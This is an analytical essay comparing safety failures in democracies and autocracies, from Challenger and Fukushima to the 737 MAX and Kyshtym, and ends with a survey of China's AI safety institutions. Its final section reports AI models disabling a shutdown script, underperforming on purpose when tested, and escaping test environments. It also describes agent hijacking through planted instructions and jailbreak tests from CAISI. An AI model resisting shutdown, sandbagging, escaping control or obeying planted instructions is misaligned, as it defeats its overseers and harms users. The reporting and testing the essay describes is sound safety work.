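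NASA officials rejected the comparison with Challenger because even junior employees could now halt a launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. They had a point about communication, since news of the foam strike spread across NASA within a day and engineers formed working groups without waiting for orders. But when the engineers asked for military satellite pictures of the wing, managers did not pursue the request. After Challenger, NASA had fixed the part that failed but not the way it made decisions, much as the Soviet authorities had done with the RBMK.

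*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, notes that Vaughan largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents. The board's agreement with her theory is therefore not independent confirmation, although the budget cuts and postponed repairs are facts anyone can check.

Safe flights had also made the danger look smaller. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents. At its final loss rate of 2 in 135 flights, a run that long without a loss would happen by chance about 27 percent of the time.

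The US Navy did better after losing USS Thresher in 1963. It set up SUBSAFE, a program that certifies submarine hulls, and has never lost a certified submarine. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had gone to sea without certification because of schedule pressure. The Navy works largely in secret, so publicity cannot explain the program's record.

### Fukushima's tsunami estimates

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. It flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), said that nobody could have foreseen such a wave. Later inquiries and trials established what its engineers had calculated:

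| Date | Estimate or decision |
|---|---|
| 1960s | Designers allow for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and put the main buildings 10 metres above the sea |
| Early 2002 | TEPCO raises its estimate to 5.7 metres, using an engineering society's method |
| July 2002 | A government panel of seismologists warns that a great tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast |
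| Spring 2008 | TEPCO's engineers apply the panel's warning and calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres |
| July 2008 | Executives ask the engineering society to study the question further instead of starting work on defences |
| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO reports the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator |

The executives had an argument for waiting, since seismologists disagreed about the 2002 warning and a seawall would have been expensive. But while the study continued, they could have moved some generators uphill or made rooms watertight for much less.

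Japan's nuclear regulator gave TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, little reason to hurry. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its retired officials often took jobs with the companies they had supervised. By 2006 both the regulator and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant's buildings could cut off all electricity. A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that they had "deliberately postponed" decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

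### Whether the disaster was "made in Japan"

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a different emphasis in the English version of the report. He called the accident a disaster "made in Japan" and blamed reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, groupism and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. *Telling foreigners Japanese culture caused Fukushima* (2012), a post on a University of Tokyo mailing list, called this account more fatalistic than the Japanese version's.

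In *Stop blaming Fukushima on Japan's culture*, Curtis (2012) objected that if culture explains behaviour, nobody has to take responsibility. He saw the same habit of putting the organization before the public in the American banks that failed in 2008. He also asked how a supposedly obedient people could have produced a report that attacked authority so fiercely.

Some people on the mailing list defended part of Kurokawa's claim. Kasza (2012) pointed out that a few individuals who defy a stereotype do not disprove a statement about a culture. Slater (2012) complained that people were confusing the issue by treating culture as a moral excuse. He had a point, because a habit of deference could help explain why nobody overruled TEPCO's executives, who would still be responsible for their decision.

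The strongest evidence against the cultural explanation is that engineers from the same national culture built another Japanese nuclear plant, Onagawa, on higher ground. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but its owner, a different utility, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely.

Blaming an accident on national culture can also make other countries learn less from it. Kinmonth (2012) repeated a warning that such blame lets people claim nuclear power is safe outside Japan. Japanese experts had made the same mistake about other countries. A foreign former member of Japan's nuclear safety committees wrote in the Financial Times' *My time in Japan's closed nuclear village* (2012) that officials had repeatedly told him the United States and the Soviet Union lacked Japan's thoroughness.

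Korean Air helps show how far a culture of deference determines safety, because the airline changed how its crews worked without waiting for South Korean society to change. South Korea was already a democracy when one of the airline's jets hit a hill in Guam in 1997, killing 228 people. American investigators criticized the crew for not challenging the captain. The airline then hired a manager from Delta Air Lines, made English the working language of the cockpit and trained junior pilots to speak up. After a cargo crash in December 1999, it had no fatal accident for at least 25 years. New aircraft and better general training also helped, so the changes in how crews communicated do not explain all of the improvement.

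### What Boeing did not tell pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor made a system called MCAS repeatedly push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing developed the airliner in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would let airlines avoid costly simulator training. MCAS compensated for how the engines changed the aircraft's handling. Engineers first gave it a small role in rare conditions, then gave it more power over the tail while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if pilots needed simulator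 training, so its managers had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

The FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. Some delegation is unavoidable, because a manufacturer knows its own design best. But a congressional investigation found that FAA managers also overruled the agency's own engineers who raised concerns.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. It had also known since 2017 that a light meant to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. Days after that crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin that described how to respond but did not name MCAS.

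Pilots learned about the system that November, yet the aircraft kept flying. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, and it gave Boeing time to develop one. The second crash came three months later. China's regulator grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did the same two days later.

### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 allow a closer comparison of secrecy, because both happened at military sites that made plutonium for bombs. On 29 September a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak works in the Urals after its cooling failed. The accident is called Kyshtym, after the nearest town shown on maps, because maps omitted the closed city where the workers lived. On 10 October operators at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England, found one of the site's two plutonium reactors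 on fire.

Haste contributed to the accident at Windscale. The British government wanted material for a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could stop it, and operators ran the reactor in ways its designers had not planned. They periodically heated its graphite to release built-up energy. During the procedure that led to the accident, they heated the graphite a second time too soon, relying on instruments that were not in the hottest parts of the reactor and working without a proper manual.

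| | Windscale | Kyshtym |
|---|---|---|
| First public account | Officials acknowledged the fire within days | A local newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights |
| Protection of residents | Ban on local milk from 12 October | Evacuation of about 10,000 people over nearly two years, without an explanation |
| Official report to the public | Government white paper on 8 November 1957 | None until 1989 |
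| What the government withheld | The full inquiry report, until January 1988 | The accident itself, for 32 years |

William Penney, who led Britain's bomb program, finished the inquiry into the Windscale fire in about ten days. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan refused to publish Penney's full report. Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share nuclear weapons secrets again, and feared that evidence of British incompetence would turn Congress against him. The government's white paper blamed poor instruments and organization, but also "faults of judgment" by the operating staff, who had risked their lives to put the fire out and could not cite the full evidence in their defence. Britain's first official estimate of the resulting cancers, in 1982, also left out polonium, which the reactor had been making for bombs. Officials added it the next year after an outside researcher noticed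 the omission.

The Soviet concealment was far more harmful. British families knew within days that they should not drink the milk, while some Soviet villagers lived on contaminated land for months. Western governments helped keep the Kyshtym accident secret. The CIA had reports of it by about 1960 but said nothing publicly. In 1976 the exiled scientist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released documents the following year, after an American campaign group requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

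### What outsiders could find out afterwards

Democratic institutions did little to prevent these accidents. In 1985 an outside panel told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as routine, but NASA continued to do so. Reporters were free to write about the O-rings, the 15.7-metre wave and MCAS, but they did not know about them. Before the accidents, the engineers faced much the same obstacles as those who had worked on the RBMK, apart from the danger of arrest.

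Outsiders had much more power once people had died. Four Thiokol engineers testified about the teleconference within a month of the Challenger accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem from the flight reviews, but the commission checked the records and found that the reviews for Challenger's last flight did not mention it. By contrast, a Soviet investigator of Chernobyl needed a sympathetic judge's help to see comparable evidence. Thiokol removed Allan McDonald, an engineer who had argued against the launch, from his post after he testified. Congress objected, and the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

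The House Committee on Science and Technology then reviewed the commission's work, so NASA had to satisfy more than one inquiry. Japan also had competing inquiries. The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations published its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) less than three weeks after parliament's commission had reported. Boeing had to give Congress its employees' private messages, and bereaved families sued the company.

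Inquiries in democracies can take longer than those in authoritarian states, but the people under investigation have less control over what becomes public. China published its report on the Wenzhou train collision five months after the accident, while the U.S. House committee that investigated the 737 MAX published its report 18 months after the second crash.

Even that advantage can fail when a government invokes national security, as Macmillan did. Courts have also seldom punished the people in charge. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, and that June an appeals court cancelled an order for four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. Boeing paid large settlements, but in November 2025 an American judge dismissed the criminal case against it at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors had charged only one Boeing employee,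 a test pilot who dealt with the FAA, and he was acquitted in 2022.

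## Whether accident statistics show an effect of regime

Engineers have made much the same mistakes in dictatorships and democracies, but they may not make them equally often. Case histories cannot settle this, because writers choose which accidents to study, governments influence which ones become known, and authoritarian countries have usually been poorer than democracies. Statistics can correct for some of these problems, but most existing studies count deaths in natural disasters or traffic rather than in mines, factories or rocket accidents.

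### How disasters enter the record

Chernobyl, Banqiao and Challenger became famous because they ended in disaster. To estimate how dangerous the organizations behind them were, a researcher would also need to count the reactors, dams and spacecraft that similar organizations ran for years without a fatal accident.

Concealment adds another bias. A historian who listed the world's nuclear accidents in 1970 would have included the fire at Windscale but probably not the explosion at Kyshtym, and might have concluded that Britain was more careless than the Soviet Union. Since the Soviet archives opened, the bias may have reversed, because writers are more drawn to a concealed disaster than to one that newspapers covered at the time.

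Many cross-national studies take their accident data from EM-DAT, a disaster database at a Belgian university. According to *Characteristics of technological disasters*, the database includes an accident if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. Most accidents that kill one or two workers therefore never appear. The threshold also magnifies the effect of concealment, because a mine owner who reports 8 deaths instead of 14 may remove the whole accident from the database rather than just six deaths.

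The effects of income and industrialization are just as hard to separate from those of regime. American coal mines recorded 3,242 deaths in 1907, or about 7 per million tonnes, under an elected government and a free press. China's official rate in 2002 was 4.9. A researcher comparing the two countries in 2002 would find an enormous gap and might attribute it to politics, though much of it would reflect how far each had industrialized. Comparing China in 2002 with America in 1907 is also slightly misleading, because Chinese engineers could draw on a century of other countries' experience with gas and ventilation.

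### Correcting for unreported deaths

If *T* is the true number of deaths and *r* is the reporting rate, the official count is *R* = *rT*, and the true number is *T* = *R*/*r*. Suppose two countries each dig 100 million tonnes of coal a year:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 60 | 90 |
| Reporting rate | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| True deaths | 150 | 100 |

Country A's official accident count is a third lower than Country B's, although A actually has 50 percent more accidents. These official counts rank the two countries in the wrong order whenever the share of its accidents that A reports is less than two-thirds of the share that B reports.

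Correcting for underreporting is simple if the reporting rate is known, but it usually is not. The sharp break in Chinese accident counts at the death ceilings suggests that officials altered some figures, but it does not show what share of all deaths they left out. Measuring that share requires an independent count of the same deaths.

China made such a check possible for air pollution when it introduced automatic monitors to replace readings that local officials could influence. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the switch, which cities made on different days. The switch itself would not change the air, so a sudden jump in the figures would point to earlier misreporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported PM10, a measure of fine airborne particles, rose by 35 percent immediately and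 stayed higher. If the automatic readings were correct, the old ones had captured only about 74 percent of the pollution (1/1.35). People also began searching online more often for face masks and air filters, so the false readings had probably kept some of them from protecting themselves.

In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. If accident reporting follows the same pattern, the most dangerous mines report the smallest share of their deaths, and official figures understate the difference between safe and dangerous mines. But a death is harder to hide than a pollution reading because the victim's family knows about it. The study also covers only one country, so it cannot show whether democracies misreport less.

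Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared autocracies and democracies by setting official economic growth against brightness at night, which satellites record and governments can hardly fake. Across 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent would be reported as 2.7 percent. Martinez found more exaggeration where governments had stronger reasons to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints.

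In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez exposes way dictators exaggerate economic performance*, Martinez said that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that others can verify, such as trade, and instead inflate public investment and government consumption. Outsiders can also easily verify airliner crashes. The 35 percent figure for exaggerated growth cannot simply be applied to accidents, because officials have different reasons for misreporting growth and deaths.

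Overstated growth also distorts studies of accidents. Researchers often compare countries with the same GDP per person to remove the effect of poverty. If an autocracy grows by 2 percent a year but reports 2.7 percent, its official GDP will be about 15 percent too high after 20 years. A researcher who uses the official figure will then compare it with democracies that are actually richer, and may blame the regime for accidents that poverty caused. This error exaggerates the effect of authoritarian rule, whereas hidden deaths make it look smaller.

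### What a clean record can prove

When an organization has had no accidents, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high its risk could still be. If each flight independently has a probability *p* of killing its crew, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small. This is the 95 percent upper bound, because if the risk were any higher, *n* safe flights in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

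On 25 November 2026, China launched two of its own astronauts and a Pakistani, the first foreign visitor to its space station, according to Xinhua's *Launch of Shenzhou-24 crewed spaceship a complete success* (2026). Global Times' *China successfully launches Shenzhou-24 crewed spaceship with Pakistani astronaut* (2026) describes it as the 24th Shenzhou flight. Six of the 24 launches carried no crew, leaving 18 that did. China has lost no crew, so the upper bound on the rate of crew loss is 3/18, or about 17 percent (15 percent by the exact formula). The bound is slightly higher for complete flights, because the latest crew had only just reached orbit.

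NASA's Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, a rate of 1.5 percent. Because two losses are so few, the shuttle's underlying risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 percent. If China's Shenzhou spacecraft had the same 1.5 percent risk per flight, it would still have had a 76 percent chance of completing 18 flights safely. China would need a total of about 200 safe flights to bring the upper bound on Shenzhou's risk down to 1.5 percent, which would take another 90 years at two crewed launches a year.

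The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same from one flight to the next, but Chinese engineers keep changing the rocket. According to Global Times, they made 12 improvements for this launch alone, including better seals and a manual backup for separating the rocket from its tower.

A clean record is also misleading if the count starts just after the last fatal accident, because such a count always shows no deaths. The more than 130 Soyuz flights since 1971 have had no crew deaths, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the rate of fatal flights. Including the two fatal flights among the first ten gives a rate of about 1.4 percent for the whole program, almost the same as the shuttle's.

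China's airlines offer much stronger evidence because they fly so much. They flew more than 100 million hours between the fatal crashes of 2010 and 2022. At a rate of one fatal accident per 10 million hours, they would have had about ten in that time, rather than none. Starting the count after the 2010 crash makes their record look better here too, but not nearly enough to explain so large a difference.

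### Studies across countries

Few studies, if any, test how regime type affects deaths in factories, mines or aircraft while adjusting for both income and underreporting. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) examines a related question using death rates by cause in 170 countries. It scores each country's democratic experience by adding up its yearly democracy ratings since 1900, with slightly less weight for older years.

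Changes in this score explained about 18 percent of the variation in transport deaths within countries, while GDP per person explained about 7 percent. In their model, a one-point rise in the score led to about 2 percent fewer transport deaths over 20 years, mostly because governments spent more on health. When they removed free and fair elections from the score, the link with transport deaths was no longer statistically significant.

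This is evidence that democracy makes everyday life safer, but most transport deaths happen on roads. They depend more on speed limits, seat belts, drunk driving and emergency surgery than on whether an engineer can stop a launch. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant effect on unintentional injuries, a broad group that includes falls, drownings, burns and many industrial accidents. They also compared 15 countries that became democratic with weighted averages of similar countries that stayed autocratic. This is a better design, but they used it to study adult life expectancy, not accidents. Life expectancy rose by 3 percent in ten years relative to the comparison group.

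Tselios and Tompkins, in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, examined natural and technological disasters in 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. They looked at whether a country had a disaster in a given year and compared each country with itself over time. They found that income, education and population density mattered more than politics, and found no evidence that the composition of the government made a difference. However, the composition of a government is not the same as its regime type. Their method also gets no information from countries that had a disaster every year, which may exclude very large countries such as China. They found very weak evidence that better governance makes disasters more likely, but this could be a reporting effect, since competent governments record accidents that others miss.

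Corruption has a clearer link with industrial accidents. *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* (Yamamura, 2011) covered 98 countries, mostly from 1984 to 2008. A one-point improvement on a corruption scale from 0 to 6 was associated with about 9 to 12 percent fewer technological disasters, after adjusting for income, population and the size of industry. The method removed every stable difference between countries, including long-standing differences in democracy, so it cannot show the effect of regime type. China, India and Nigeria had far more disasters than the other countries. India's high count suggests that a large population and a growing industry can produce many accidents in a democracy too.

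To check whether corruption was the cause, Yamamura also predicted corruption levels from each country's legal tradition and share of Catholics. In some versions of this analysis, the estimated effect of corruption was seven to ten times as large as before. That seems too large to be true, and legal tradition may well affect safety in ways unrelated to corruption.

Natural disasters offer a cleaner comparison in one respect, because governments do not affect whether an earthquake happens. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, found that rich countries had as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and that democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. His data covered 73 countries from 1980 to 2002, so the Banqiao collapse of 1975 did not affect the result. If autocracies hide deaths, the true gap between them and democracies is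 wider than he measured. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) reviews later research and reaches a similar conclusion about democracy, and also finds that corruption makes countries more vulnerable. These findings concern preparation and rescue, so they support the view that authoritarian governments handle disasters worse but do not show how often reactors or rockets fail.

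### Political change within one country

Studying one country before and after a political change removes many of the differences in geography, history and equipment that complicate comparisons between countries. Glasnost, Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness in the late 1980s, is an obvious case to study, but it also brought old accidents to light. Between 1989 and 1990 the Soviet public learned of the R-16, Kyshtym, Plesetsk and K-19 accidents, some of them about 30 years old. Counting these accidents by the date they were disclosed would make it falsely appear that safety had collapsed.

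Counting accidents by the date they happened corrects for the late disclosure of famous disasters, but not for the underreporting of ordinary accidents. Suppose true deaths in an industry fall from 1,000 to 700 a year while the share reported rises from 50% to 90%. Reported deaths then rise from 500 to 630, so an industry that has become safer and more open appears more dangerous.

Other changes happened at the same time. Gorbachev began a campaign against alcohol in May 1985, and accidental deaths fell sharply before the campaign weakened. Chernobyl frightened ministries into taking precautions, and the economy then began to shrink. The effects of a political change can also take years to appear. The Seongsu Bridge in Seoul opened in 1979 under a dictatorship and collapsed in 1994, killing 32 people. South Korea had made its transition to democracy in 1987, so a simple comparison of the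 years before and after would attribute those deaths to democracy.

The breakup of the Soviet Union may offer a better test. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Belarus all inherited Soviet railways and locomotives, but the three Baltic states became stable democracies while Belarus soon returned to authoritarian rule. Researchers could compare deaths and injuries per train-kilometre from similar starting points. The Baltic states also grew richer and joined the European Union in 2004, which could also have affected safety, so the most useful years to compare would be those before they received EU money and adopted EU safety rules.

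### Data that would settle the question

Even with honest reporting, a study can detect an effect of regime only if there are enough accidents. If authoritarian rule doubled the accident rate, and authoritarian and democratic countries did the same amount of work, two-thirds of all accidents would happen in the authoritarian countries instead of half. A study would need about 70 accidents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance. Crewed spaceflight and nuclear power will not produce that many for a very long time. Mines, railways and chemical plants do, but their figures depend more on honest reporting. If authoritarian countries reported half as large a share of their accidents as democracies did, the official figures would show no difference even if the true rate were double.

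A convincing study would therefore need counts that do not pass through the officials responsible for safety. Hospital records, widows' pension claims, satellite images and seismic recordings of explosions could each reveal accidents missing from the official list. Comparing two such sources would help researchers estimate how many accidents both had missed. Researchers would also need the number of hours worked, not just the tonnes of coal produced.

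The time operators take to correct a known fault would be more informative than the number of accidents, because faults are far more common. When an aircraft manufacturer finds a defect, regulators typically set a deadline for repairing every aircraft of that type, so researchers could compare how quickly airlines in different countries comply. They would have to match the airlines by income and fleet age, and send independent inspectors to check a sample of repairs. If airlines in authoritarian states were still slower, politics would be a more likely cause than poverty.

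If airlines in authoritarian states corrected known faults as quickly as airlines elsewhere, that would not show that mines or missile factories in those states are just as safe, because foreign governments can ban an unsafe airline from their airports but have no such power over a mine. To compare domestic industries, researchers would need each ministry's own records of when it learned of each fault and when it corrected it, which authoritarian governments have the most reason to keep secret.

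## Safety institutions in China's AI sector

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is too new in any country for useful comparisons of accident rates. To judge how safely Chinese developers work, one has to look instead at who writes the rules, who tests the models, who is told about failures and who can stop a release.

### Companies under party-state supervision

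Companies rather than ministries build most of China's frontier AI. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent are large internet firms, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are younger and specialize in AI. Many of them release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. State-backed laboratories, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also train models and study their risks.

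The founders of these companies know what the leadership wants, even though the government does not run the companies as the Soviet ministry ran its reactor institutes. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive received invitations to meet Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Xi was pressing for rapid adoption of AI and independence from foreign technology.

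The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It shares this role with the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, public security and state security, the economic planning commission and the army. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, while those in charge lack the skill to test them.

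### What companies must test before release

Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in February 2024. A tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones.

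The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values". Others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. The committee also asked developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these abilities.

A 90 percent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive text, but one correct set of instructions for a weapon could cause a disaster. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

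The CAC's process can still delay a product. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished the rules, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

### Loss of control in official documents

TC260 addresses more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. In the first version, its experts wrote that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power. In Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede this behavior, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. They also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's use, intelligence and scale, as SESEC's *TC260 Published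 AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains.

The framework is not binding, though the Carnegie Endowment thought it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new laws.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats the danger as hypothetical. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real external systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could do so faster than humans can foresee or control. This account matches what Western laboratories have reported.

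The document calls for equal weight on development and safety, but in the same sentence names innovation as the "first priority". It also lists foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips, among the safety risks inherent in AI. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, notes that the document includes threats to ideological security and cultural diversity alongside catastrophic risks.

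Several other official measures mention AI safety, with varying force:

- **The national emergency plan.** In February 2025 the party and the State Council published a revised plan that names AI among the risks for which officials must prepare. TC260 later issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but they refer only briefly to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.
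- **The revised Cybersecurity Law.** Legislators added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, Concordia AI reports.
- **Rules on human-like AI services.** Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. The final text dropped requirements that industry would have found hard to meet at scale, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.
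- **The agent policy of May 2026.** An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also wanted users to keep the final decision.

A mandatory national standard for agent safety was still being drafted in September 2026. It would matter more than the frameworks because companies would have to comply with it. Legal experts had also drafted their own AI laws by October, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, but their drafts have no legal force.

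### CnAISDA and its foreign counterparts

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its leaders call it China's version of the AI safety institutes created by Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews about it, describe it as a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University (whose address and telephone number it uses), the two state-backed laboratories, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models, and the other mainly supports industrial development.

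The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. They can take a warning to people near the top, which few Soviet engineers could do. But the association's main work in 2025 was to represent China abroad and advise the government, and its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

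| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | Government body | Part of the Commerce Department |
| Tests frontier models itself | No, as of mid-2025, though some members do | Yes | Yes |
| Publishes results under its own name | No test results of its own, as of mid-2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Can stop a release | No | No | No |

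The British institute, UK AISI, has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), has agreed to support AI testing for federal procurement, according to NIST. This role gives CAISI practical leverage.

Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, but the scheme is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The Western advantage is therefore in public testing rather than in power to block a release.

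### What Chinese developers have promised and published

Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign an international safety pledge, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments organized by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. Companies renewed these commitments under CnAISDA in July 2025, but DeepSeek was absent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul pledge and called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

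The most detailed Chinese framework came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. In July 2025 they published the framework, which covers monitoring and managing frontier risks, together with test results. Under it, developers should test a model for extreme dangers before releasing it, but neither organization can make DeepSeek or Alibaba follow it.

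Concordia AI also runs a public risk monitor that evaluates frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of such a rise can come from models becoming more capable. Concordia AI has a stake in these findings because it helped write the framework it wants companies to adopt, but it still provides a useful check by publishing bad news about the industry from Beijing.

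CAICT's tests are more closely tied to the state. CAICT invites companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies that expect to fail can choose not to register, so a list of good results would overstate how safe the industry is.

Some companies changed their safety practices in the second half of 2026. In September, Concordia AI's newsletters reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In October, they reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on offensive cyber work in Moonshot's Kimi. The staged release matters most for safety, because a developer that finds a problem early can still halt the rollout.

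The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has graded AI companies on safety. In July 2025 it failed both Chinese companies it assessed, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and gave the best American company a C+. The institute acknowledged that it was rewarding self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese business, and that Chinese companies face government rules instead. The grades are therefore better evidence of what companies publish than of how carefully they work.

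### American tests of DeepSeek

The most specific figures on a Chinese developer's safeguards come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and two of its tests concerned safeguards.

One test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert an agent from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The other test used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American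 models.

CAISI had an interest in the outcome. The administration had told it to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as an American win in a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". The finding that DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models is the most open to dispute, because someone had to decide which narratives were misleading. The jailbreak result is easier to check, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the test, but it covers only one technique, and another might produce a smaller gap.

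CAISI's next report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), found the new model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, although CAISI had found in 2025 that DeepSeek cost more. This suggests that CAISI's staff do not report only what embarrasses China. The report also placed V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen implied a gap of about two months. But CAISI published no safeguard results for V4, so the figures of 94 and 8 percent describe models from 2025 and may be out of date.

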